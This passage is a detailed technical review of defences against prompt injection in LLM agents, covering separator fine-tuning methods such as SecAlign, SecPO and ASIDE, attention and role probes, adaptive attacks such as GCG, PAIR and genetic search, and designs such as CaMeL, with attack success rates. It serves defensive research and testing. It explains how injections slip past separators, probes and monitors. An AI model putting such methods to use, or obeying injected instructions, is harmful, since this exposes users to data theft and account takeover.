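The experiments are good evidence that style affects both internal representations and obedience. Ye and colleagues also conclude that the boundary set by tags does not exist in the model's internal representations. A low "tool" probability can't establish that, because the model might keep the information in a form these probes don't measure. The rewriting also changed the internal state only indirectly, through the text, so it may have weakened the attack in some other way. All four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the predictions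 of attack success come from the smallest.

A later test found a weaker signal. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text. These measurements distinguished attacks from harmless text in matching templates with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was exploratory and used a different role and prompt format, so it doesn't contradict the results of Ye and colleagues, but it suggests that role probes don't reliably identify attacks in every setting.

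### The distraction effect

ASTRA and Checkpoint-GCG produced strings that moved a model's attention towards the injected instruction. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, had already seen a similar shift with handwritten injections and called it the distraction effect. For each attention head, they added up the weights from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction. On Llama3-8B, some heads' attention to the user's instruction was much lower when the data contained an injection. Attacks with higher success rates also left less total attention on the user's instruction.

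The effect is concentrated in a few heads. Hung and colleagues selected those that satisfied

(normal mean − 4 × normal SD) − (attack mean + 4 × attack SD) > 0

where each mean is the head's average attention to the instruction and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on normal data, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.10 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The formula gives 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22, so the head qualifies. Only about 0.3% of Llama3-8B's heads did.

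Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 random sentences and one basic attack. The average attention of these heads distinguished attacks from normal data on two other test sets, with AUROCs of 0.97 or higher on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The same heads therefore respond to quite different injections.

This doesn't establish that lost attention causes the model to obey. The attack data contained a command and the normal data usually didn't, so the heads might respond to any command, whether or not the model follows it. Comparing successful and failed attempts with the same injection would be more informative. The measure also selects heads only for attention moving away from the instruction, so it would miss heads that change in another way, as *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out.

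ASTRA provides better evidence that shifted attention causes the defence to fail, because it searched for strings that would shift attention and those strings often defeated the defence. But these strings may also change other things in the model. A more direct test would hold the relevant heads' attention on the user's instruction and check whether the injection still worked.

### Too few kinds of attack

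Defensive fine-tuning resembles adversarial training of image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing the brightness of many pixels very slightly. To prevent this, developers look for the most damaging small change to each training picture and train the classifier to give the right label anyway:

choose weights to minimise the average of [ max over small δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

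Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and δ is the change. The resulting classifier resists the kinds of changes it was trained on much better than others, such as larger changes or rotations. By analogy, a model trained on attacks that use appended instructions and fake answers might resist those attacks but few others.

The GPT-3.5 model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned seemed to rely on recognising a familiar kind of sentence rather than on where the sentence came from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, found that models trained on injections at the end of the data were much less robust when the attack put text at both the beginning and the end.

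The parallel is inexact in several ways. Text has no natural equivalent of the limit on δ. StruQ and SecAlign also leave out the "max" in the formula, since they train on injections prepared in advance and never search for the injection that would do the most damage to the current model. Such a search would be harder with text, because gradients are a poor guide to which token to substitute.

The correct answer can also be less clear than in image classification. A photo of a cat still shows a cat after a slight change in brightness, but whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document depends on what the user asked for.

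### Marking every token

If delimiters are too weak a signal, a developer can mark each token's role in its embedding. The application tracks which text came from a web page and passes that information to the model separately from the text, so an attacker can't change the role marking by typing a delimiter.

Wu and colleagues add a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding:

final embedding = token embedding + role embedding

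System instructions, user instructions, data and the model's own output each have their own role embedding. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, these four embeddings add only 16,384 weights. As with datamarking, every word is marked, here with its role. Wu and colleagues report average robustness gains of up to 15.75% on a test based on StruQ and up to 18.68% on one based on the instruction hierarchy.

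*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees instead. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair (a, b) to (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The embedding's length stays the same. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

The ASIDE team trained six base models on ordinary instruction data without any attacks. Their comparison models had special delimiter tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data, so the test measured what the rotation added to a separator. SEP scores rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, and the models stayed about as useful on most measures. Average attack success fell as follows:

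| Test set | Delimiters only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks at the end | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, varied positions | 45% | 36% |

The individual results behind the averages vary widely. For StruQ's attacks placed at the end of the data, the success rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. In the same comparison, Wu and colleagues' learned role embeddings gave almost no improvement on average. This conflicts with their own results, perhaps partly because the models and training data differed.

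ASIDE also tests whether a linear classifier can identify data tokens from the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. With rotated embeddings, ASIDE's method, the classifier was perfect at the embedding layer and remained more accurate in later layers than with the other methods. With learned role embeddings, it was also perfect at first, but its accuracy fell to about the level of the delimiter-only model. Even the delimiter-only model's representations allowed a reliable distinction after several layers, so a model can have information about a token's role and still fail to act on it. This is a reason to doubt the stronger conclusion of Ye and colleagues, although the two teams studied different models and trained their classifiers differently.

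In another experiment, the team left the text of SEP's injected questions unchanged but gave their tokens ordinary instruction embeddings instead of rotated ones. The model then followed the questions almost twice as often. Because only the role mark changed, this is stronger causal evidence than the attention measurements. But the model still followed some questions when their tokens had the rotated embeddings that mark data.

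Both teams measured their gains with fixed attacks, so the results don't show how much protection would remain against an attacker who adapts. An attacker with the weights could still run GCG on an ASIDE model, using the rotated embeddings in the gradient calculation, and one without them could write text that gives the model a plausible reason to act.

### Where the explanations disagree

If role marks are too weak, stronger marks should reduce attacks of all kinds without training on attacks. ASIDE's average results fit this prediction, but the small effect on some models suggests that a clear mark isn't enough.

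If models obey injections because they mistake them for the user's words, an injection that sounds like ordinary data should usually fail. The prerequisite trick that Nasr and colleagues often saw is a useful test of this explanation, because it can work even when a model correctly identifies the source of the text. If role probes gave successful injections of this kind a low "user" probability, role confusion couldn't explain why they work, and even perfect role marking might not stop them.

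If injections work by distracting the model, the user's task should suffer when one succeeds. This often happens, but not always. In the crow example from SEP, Llama-3 and GPT-4 gave the sentiment the user had asked for and then answered the injected question, so the injection had evidently not distracted them from the user's instruction. Hung and colleagues measured attention only before the first word of the response, so their method may miss an injection that takes effect later.

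If limited training is the main problem, training on more varied attacks should also protect against kinds that were left out. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest instead that each addition removes one shortcut and the model learns another. Results from Gemini 2.5 give some support to both views. Attack success also fell with the calendar tool, which had been left out of training, but the strongest attack there still worked nearly every time.

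## Retests of separators trained against adaptive attackers

If fine-tuned separators fail because their training covers too few kinds of attack, developers can generate strong attacks during training instead of using fixed templates. Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 this way, and in 2026 academic groups published their own training methods.

### The min-max objective

The ideal version of this training adapts the formula for image classifiers to prompts:

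choose weights to minimise the average of [ max over injections *a* of loss(instruction, data + *a*, right answer) ]

The "max" now stands for a simulated attacker's search for the most damaging injection. The search and the training have to alternate because each weight update changes which injection is most damaging.

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign train on injections from fixed templates instead of searching for the injections that maximize the model's loss, which is the "max" step in adversarial training. The model can reduce its loss on those templates almost to zero while other injections still work, and further training then changes it little.

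This shortcut is used mainly because it saves compute. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) estimates that using GCG to find the training injections would take 31,928 GPU-hours. An ordinary training run takes 2.5 hours on two GPUs, so GCG would multiply the compute by about 6,400. Adjusting the injection's embeddings directly takes less compute than GCG, since embeddings, unlike tokens, can change smoothly. *SecPO* describes six attempts at this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the SEP benchmark, handwritten attacks succeeded against the resulting models 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on templates.

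Four schemes from 2026 are designed to provide some of the benefit of training against adaptive attackers with less compute. Only SecPO searches for injections against the model as it trains.

### Injections whose answers are almost right

LocalAlign, published in May, changes the instructions injected into training examples. Suppose the user wants a true-or-false answer about a weather forecast, and the right answer is "True". A Meta SecAlign training example might inject a multiplication problem whose answer, 98, is easy to tell apart from "True". LocalAlign instead prompts a language model to write an injected question about the same forecast with the answer "False", such as whether the forecast suggests rain.

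Gong and colleagues reason that a SecAlign model is more likely to give a wrong answer that resembles the right one. Their evidence is weak, because the correlation between an answer's distance from the right one and its log-probability was −0.22, which means distance explains only about 5% of the variation. The new injections did help, though. When the team restored the usual templates, the attack success rate on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 21.5%.

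LocalAlign starts from a model with Meta SecAlign's training and continues with DPO, but gives each example its own β:

β for this example = β₀ · exp( λ · tanh( (μ − m) / s ) )

Here m is how much more likely the right answer is than the wrong one under the model, on a logarithmic scale. μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of m in the current batch, and λ controls how much β can vary. β is larger for examples where the wrong answer is nearly as likely as the right one, and tanh keeps any single example from dominating. On Qasper, a test of questions about long documents, handwritten attacks succeeded 20% of the time with a constant β and 7% with a varying one.

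The team also tried handwritten attacks that replace the reserved delimiters with neighbouring tokens, as Jia and colleagues did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on Qasper fell from 56% with Meta SecAlign to 9% with LocalAlign. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several documents, it fell from 55% to 23%. The LocalAlign model scored 73.9% on an instruction-following test, compared with 75.2% for Meta SecAlign and 80.3% for the undefended model, so most of the loss came from the Meta SecAlign stage.

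LocalAlign's GCG results look better still, but the attack was weak. GCG with neighbouring tokens succeeded on one in 208 AlpacaFarm tasks (0.48%). Ordinary GCG succeeded only 26.9% of the time against the undefended model, whereas the SecAlign team had reached at least 84% on every undefended model it tested. Ordinary GCG never succeeded against Meta SecAlign, although it had reached 20.7% in Meta's own test on the same base model. Neighbouring tokens raised GCG's success on the undefended model to 92.3%, but handwritten attacks had already reached 89.4%, so the optimisation may have added little.

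### Rewarding varied attacks

An attack model rewarded only for success tends to produce similar injections, which makes it a poor source of training data. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on injections from RL-Hammer, which had converged on two templates. The success rate of one attack left out of the training data then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

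Their scheme, RETA, published in June, also rewards the attack model for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, such as pretending that the user's task is finished. An algorithm then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions so far. A judge model scores how well these strategies explain each new injection, and the attack model earns a higher reward when the score is low. Rewarding new wordings would be simpler, but the attack model could then earn rewards by paraphrasing a single trick.

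In a trial of this reward, a held-out attack succeeded against the final defended model 20% of the time with the reward and 25% without it. This is weak evidence that the reward helps, because the two runs started from very different success rates, 50% and 20%.

The defended model is also trained with reinforcement learning on complete agent runs. It is rewarded for ignoring the injected task, completing the user's task, and reasoning before it acts. The reasoning must point out any attempt to redirect the agent and justify the next tool calls from the user's request alone. This addresses the prerequisite trick more directly than a tag does, because the model has to consider whether the user's request calls for the extra step. In a pilot with simpler training, adding such reasoning reduced the success rate of a genetic search from 40.0% to 27.5%. The agent completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks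 with the reasoning and 49.5% without it, compared with 61.9% for the undefended model.

RETA implements only part of the min-max objective. It trains its attack model against a frozen, undefended model, so training never requires the attack model to produce an injection that beats the defence.

He et al. report that each of six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Each attack had only 40 cases per model, so the averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes out of 240. An attack that succeeded in 3 of 40 cases would count as "less than 10%", but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 2% to 20%. The attacks may also have been fairly weak. Genetic search succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B in only 57.5% of cases, even though the team had picked cases where the model was vulnerable.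 The search by Nasr et al. succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on models without a prompt defence.

### Feedback on every token

DPO compares whole answers, but often only part of a model's answer follows an injection. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of biodiversity and the injection asks for a sentence about winter, the model may explain biodiversity well and then add the sentence. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) therefore give each token its own score.

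The model in training answers the prompt with the injection. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same prompt without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer:

score = log p₀(token | clean prompt, answer so far) − log p(token | injected prompt, answer so far)

Suppose the model in training gives the first word of the injected sentence a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.001. The score is about −6.2, so training makes that word much less likely. If a word in the biodiversity explanation has a probability of 0.5 in the model being trained and 0.6 in the frozen copy, it scores about +0.18, so training makes it slightly more likely. The penalty applies mainly to the start of the injected sentence, because the frozen copy also receives the answer so far and can often predict how a sentence will end.

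SecOPD, published in August, uses on-policy distillation, in which a second model rates the answers of the model being trained. This improves the training signal, but the training injections still come from templates, so SecOPD leaves out the "max" step of min-max training, the search for the strongest attacks.

Peng and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen3.6-27B, training a fresh PISmith attack model against each one. The attack models had ten attempts on each of 1,024 SEP items. They succeeded on 94.0% of items against Meta SecAlign, 61.2% against a version trained with GRPO and 9.0% against SecOPD. GRPO training scored each answer as a whole, while SecOPD scored each token, but the two also used different mixtures of injections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of per-token scoring.

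SecOPD matched the undefended model's average of 88.1% on seven utility tests. On AgentDojo, the static attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta SecAlign, but SecOPD completed only 79.8% of the user's tasks during these attacks, compared with 90.7% for Meta SecAlign.

### Attacking the model as it trains

SecPO, published in October, comes from the Berkeley group behind StruQ and SecOPD. It changes both the training injections and the loss.

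For each of 19,157 training examples, a PAIR search makes 240 attempts against the current model, about 4.6 million in total, and keeps the injection that a judge model scores highest. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, far less than the estimate for GCG. For Qwen3.6-27B, the team reused the injections from the Llama run, so the larger model never trained on attacks aimed at it.

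The new loss corrects what the team sees as a flaw in using DPO for security. In DPO, the frozen copy of the undefended model also receives the injected prompt. It often favours the attacker's answer, so DPO encourages the new model to stay close to insecure behaviour. SecPO gives the frozen copy the clean prompt instead:

loss = −log σ( β · log [ p(w | injected) / p₀(w | clean) ] − β · log [ p(l | injected) / p₀(l | clean) ] )

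Suppose the injection shifts the frozen copy's preference towards the attacker's answer by 40 on the logarithmic scale. With β at 0.1, the scaled gap in SecPO's formula is 4 smaller than in DPO's. When the DPO gap reaches 4, the training pressure is σ(−4), or about 0.018, and learning from that example has almost stopped. The SecPO gap is then still 0, and its training pressure is 0.5, about 28 times as strong.

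SecPO therefore continues to train hardest on the examples that the injection influenced most. In a test on Llama with the same template injections, the average log-probability of the attacker's answers fell to about −700 with SecPO and −400 with DPO.

### The same model under the same attacks

*SecPO* compares three training methods on one model, Qwen3.6-27B. In the table, "optimised" means the injections the PAIR search found against Llama. PISmith had ten attempts per SEP item, and the genetic search had up to 800.

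| Training method | Training injections | PISmith | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 100% |
| DPO (Meta SecAlign) | Templates | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| DPO | Optimised | 6.5% | 60.9% |
| SecOPD | Templates | 9.0% | 86.7% |
| SecOPD | Optimised | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| SecPO | Optimised | 1.8% | 13.3% |

The most striking result is for SecOPD with templates, which the genetic search broke on 86.7% of items, compared with 9.0% for PISmith. Some of this gap must come from the difference between 10 and 800 attempts. Sparse rewards may also have limited PISmith, so an unsuccessful PISmith run, like an unsuccessful GCG run, is weak evidence that a model is secure.

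Training on optimised injections made both DPO and SecOPD more robust, and the SecPO loss reduced attack success further. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the search for training injections targeted the model being trained, the genetic search attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against Meta SecAlign, 29.2% against DPO with optimised injections, and 12.3% against SecPO. The corresponding rates for TAP were 84.6%, 31.9% and 12.2%. The average score on six utility tests barely changed, at 47.5% for SecPO and 46.9% for the undefended model. On Qwen, SecPO averaged 89.1% and the undefended model 88.9%.

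The team also reproduced the AgentDojo search by Nasr and colleagues, using the same 80 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections. The search succeeded in 81.3% of cases on the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO (7 of 80 cases, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). Successful attacks cost a median of $13.20 against SecPO and $2.56 against Meta SecAlign. SecPO completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the undefended model.

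Many of the injections that still worked used the prerequisite trick. On DTaP, a larger agent benchmark with fixed injections, 140 of 1,838 attacks succeeded against SecPO. In 75 of those, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user might not notice the attack.

Comparing figures from different papers is riskier. On SEP, six handwritten attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta SecAlign's method 28.9% of the time in the SecOPD paper but 2.9% in the SecPO paper. The two teams share members and used the same base model, so the difference probably comes from test settings, perhaps including whether the model could reason before answering. LocalAlign and RETA used smaller models and other tests, so their published figures can't be ranked against those in the table.

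### White-box attacks

The GCG test mentioned earlier is outside SecPO's stated threat model. The attack succeeded against adversarially trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 8.7% of the time with DPO and 5.8% with SecPO. On the same two versions of the model, an attack that imitates the delimiters with neighbouring tokens succeeded 9.7% of the time with DPO and 10.6% with SecPO. Both differences are small, so SecPO's large advantage against injections written by language models did not carry over to these attacks.

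The SecPO team didn't test ASTRA or Checkpoint-GCG. They released the weights of both the defended and undefended models, so an attacker could try the method Yang and colleagues used on SecAlign, and work through mixtures of the two sets of weights.

### How much the low figures mean

SecPO's figures are stronger evidence than those first reported for StruQ and SecAlign, at least for black-box attacks. The team used varied payloads rather than mainly one harmless payload, and ran three attacks from scratch against the finished model, including a reproduction of the search that had broken its predecessor. The same attacks succeeded at least 78.8% of the time against Meta SecAlign, so SecPO's low figures can't be explained by ineffective attacks.

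The evidence for the other schemes is weaker. The genetic search overturned SecOPD's main result. LocalAlign's GCG test was too weak to show much, and RETA's adaptive tests were small. LocalAlign and RETA may still be good defences, and LocalAlign's gains on unfamiliar tasks are encouraging.

The genetic search and TAP were not part of SecPO's training, but both resemble PAIR, because in all three a language model rewrites readable text in response to feedback. SecPO may therefore be less secure against a quite different method. SecAlign also resisted attacks that broke undefended models, until Checkpoint-GCG defeated it.

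None of the four papers contains a test of these defences by an unconnected group. SecPO's retest of SecOPD comes closest, but three of SecPO's five authors also worked on SecOPD. An outside test of SecPO should be affordable, since its team has released the attack code and estimates that a full search of all 80 AgentDojo cases with cheaper attack models would cost less than $200.

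## What the results mean for using and testing heuristic defences

A separator can be worth having because it reduces the number of successful attacks, yet still be too unreliable to serve as a security boundary. A security boundary is a part of a system that the other parts can assume will hold, such as the separation of commands from data in a modern database. A company uses a separator as a boundary if it lets an assistant send email unsupervised because the separator should make the assistant ignore instructions in the inbox.

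### Separators as one layer

The case for keeping separators is that they often work well against static attacks, and tags add only a few lines to the prompt. Someone who puts a known injection into a mass email and never finds out which assistants obeyed it is carrying out something close to a static attack. Microsoft, whose researchers proposed spotlighting, uses it alongside hardened system prompts and a detection product, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

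Layered defences help most when they fail independently. If tags stop half of all attacks and another safeguard stops 90% of the rest, one attack in 20 gets through. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that defeats both, so multiplying their failure rates can greatly overstate the protection. Nasr and colleagues also got past detectors, including combinations of them, but still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. By the same reasoning, separators are still useful against such attacks.

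The case against using a separator as the security boundary is that a determined attacker can refine an attack through repeated attempts. The median successful search against Meta SecAlign took only 37 queries. A low attack success rate can also do harm if a developer responds by giving an agent access that it wouldn't otherwise have. Some fine-tuned separators also make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

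*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. The paper makes this claim while arguing for an alternative, but nothing in the adaptive tests of separators contradicts it.

### A test procedure

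Most of the misleading results for separators came from tests that held something constant that an attacker could change, such as the payload, its position or the length of the string. A better test varies these:

1. **Fix the attacker's access in advance.** Decide whether the attacker has the weights, the output scores or only the outputs, and whether they know the user's request. With a public model, assume they have the weights. Always assume they know how the defence works.
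2. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Develop injections against the defended system, using at least two quite different methods, since one method can stall where another succeeds. Also try injections developed without the defence, because these sometimes work better.
3. **Vary the payload and its position.** Include requests that look harmless, requests for harmful actions, and tasks that resemble the user's own. Put them at the start, middle and end of the data.
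4. **Raise the budgets until the success rate levels off.** For white-box attacks, try several string lengths. For black-box attacks, report the success rate after one query, ten, a hundred and more.
5. **Randomise the starting points.** Run each search several times, and report how much the runs differ as well as how many cases at least one run broke.
6. **Add human testers** and tell them how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, and to publish them in a form that outsiders can easily query.
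7. **Report utility.** Compare the defended model with the same model undefended, both on ordinary tasks and during attacks.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the query budget. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so testing either setting alone would have given a poor idea of the other.

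In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should therefore group similar injections and report the number of distinct ones. Where possible, they should use ordinary code to check whether an attack succeeded, because Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can also be fooled.

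Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate p may be above zero. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero successes in 40 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and a tester needs about 300 cases without a success to lower this limit to 1%. The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can't prove a defence is robust, and that testers can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail to do so.

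### A fictional mail assistant

Suppose a company has built a mail assistant on an open-weight model with a fine-tuned separator. In a test with static attacks, the assistant carried out the injected task in 10 of 500 cases, an ASR of 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 4%.

That figure is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against adaptive attacks. Meta SecAlign had a similar attack success rate on static attacks, but a search then broke it in 96% of cases. The company therefore has to continue testing before it decides.

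Attackers can get the original model's weights, which are public, but not the company's private fine-tuned version. They can also open an account, send themselves an email and watch what the assistant does. The company should therefore run a black-box search for attacks on the finished product. It should also run a white-box search on its own copy of the model, to show what could happen if the weights leaked or if an attack string found on a similar model also worked on this one. Attackers can't see what a victim asks, but they can easily guess a request such as "summarise my new messages".

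The decision also depends on what the assistant can do. One version might only show summaries as plain text, while another can search the mailbox and send messages. The results below are invented:

| Further result | Summaries only | Can search and send |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks break 3 of 300 cases, and human testers find no others | Deploy | Deploy, but ask the user before sending |
| Adaptive attacks break 180 of 300 cases, typically within 40 queries | Deploy if users can tolerate some false summaries | Redesign before deploying |
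| One text works on 30% of requests the attacker hasn't seen | Deploy only if false summaries on a large scale would do little harm | Redesign before deploying |
| Attacks at the start of an email work ten times as often as at the end | Retrain with varied positions and retest | Retrain and retest before deciding |
| The separator reduces completed tasks from 85% to 70% | Try tags alone | Keep it only if it also stops many adaptive attacks |

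The company could deploy the summary version despite an adaptive ASR of 60%, but might reject the sending version at 1%. A false summary can mislead someone, which is serious if the email is an invoice. But an assistant that can search and send email could forward a password-reset link to the attacker, and one success might let the attacker take over the user's other accounts.

The summary version is only this safe if the output is plain text. If the program loads images or links automatically, an injection could send private information to the attacker by putting it in a web address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this among the risks a secure design must prevent.

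### Limiting what a successful injection can do

A developer who can't rule out a successful injection can limit the damage it does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends that designers assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the model's tools directly.

The simplest limit is least privilege, giving the model only the tools and data that the task requires. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to search the user's mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search it either.

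Developers can also limit an agent by making it ask the user before any consequential action, such as sending a message or making a payment. This works only if the user checks the action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that frequent requests defeat the purpose of automation. Confirmation requests are more useful when they are rare and show the exact recipient and text.

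Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that achieve this to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
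| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
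| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

Unlike the others, context minimisation guards against injections in the user's own message, such as text pasted from an attacker's website. The planning patterns don't cover this, because the model makes its plan from that message. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends combining plan-then-execute with other controls, and describes a version in which software checks the plan against fixed security rules before running any of it.

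### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is a version of code-then-execute that also tracks where data came from. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. It works roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program reads today's calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to John.
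2. Ordinary software runs the program. At the formatting step, it gives the calendar entries to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
3. Each piece of data carries a tag with information such as its source. Anything the program makes from that data inherits the tag.
4. Before each tool call, a monitor checks the tags on the data going into it and blocks the call if it would break a security policy.

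If a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey. But it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program contains no step that does so. The protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the instruction as an attack, so more persuasive wording wouldn't help this attack succeed.

The tags are there because a fixed program can still leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program that drafts and sends a reply. An injection gets the quarantined model to quote the user's private notes in the draft, and the program sends them without the attacker having to add a tool call. The tags mark the draft as dependent on private notes, so the monitor can block it.

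An injection in the calendar can still change what the email to John says, because the program is supposed to put calendar data there. The monitor will also let harmful calls through if its policies are too loose.

Information can also leak through the program's choices. Suppose the program accepts a meeting if the quarantined model answers "yes" and declines it otherwise. An injection could make the model answer "yes" only if the user's notes mention a merger. The reply contains none of their text, but the sender learns whether the notes mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow data but not the program's branches can miss this kind of leak.

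Designs like this also rule out some useful tasks. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the assistant has to read the list before it knows which tools it needs. A program written in advance can't allow for every list, and letting the list determine the tools would bring back the original problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off and intend their patterns for agents with a limited purpose. The tasks hardest to fit into the patterns are also among the most exposed to injection, since AgentDojo's standard attack was most successful when users told the agent to follow instructions in a document.

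For the fictional mail assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute. A separator would still be useful inside any of these designs, because the model that reads the email can be tricked into returning a false answer, and a separator may make this less likely.

### What developers report

Developers of commercial models now publish more results from adaptive attacks, mostly in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards are unusually detailed and include tests with Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The tests allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

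The first row of this table comes from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, and the other two come from its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. All three rows are for Opus 5 with reasoning switched on. The probes are an additional safeguard that inspects tool output before the model acts on it.

| Attacker | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes → with probes |
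|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, July | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade, September | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 → 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, September | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |

The stronger attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate without probes from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios. The probes stopped most of its attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes therefore help a lot against an attacker who gets only one attempt, but much less if the attacker gets 200.

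The smaller difference between July and September probably comes from a change in the test. The September runs included a safety classifier that passes some requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to attack. In the earlier attacker's test of Opus 5, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response.

Anthropic describes these tests as highly permissive, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the victim's exact set-up, and making many attempts could expose them. So 90.93% isn't an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The July figure wasn't a safe upper limit, even though Anthropic called that test adaptive too.

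Fixed attacks again gave a much more reassuring result. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 injections written by people in competitions against other models. The chance of success was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. But Stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes. All of Stronger Shade's successes came from requests that the classifier had passed to Opus 4.8, but a user of the product would have been exposed to those answers too.

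Browser tests produced the most optimistic headlines. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the model nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. According to the September card, testers developed the attacks for its 110-scenario version of the browser test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them. If the 129-scenario test in July worked the same way, its result shows that the safeguards stop attacks made for another model, but not how they would do against someone who had practised on the protected product.

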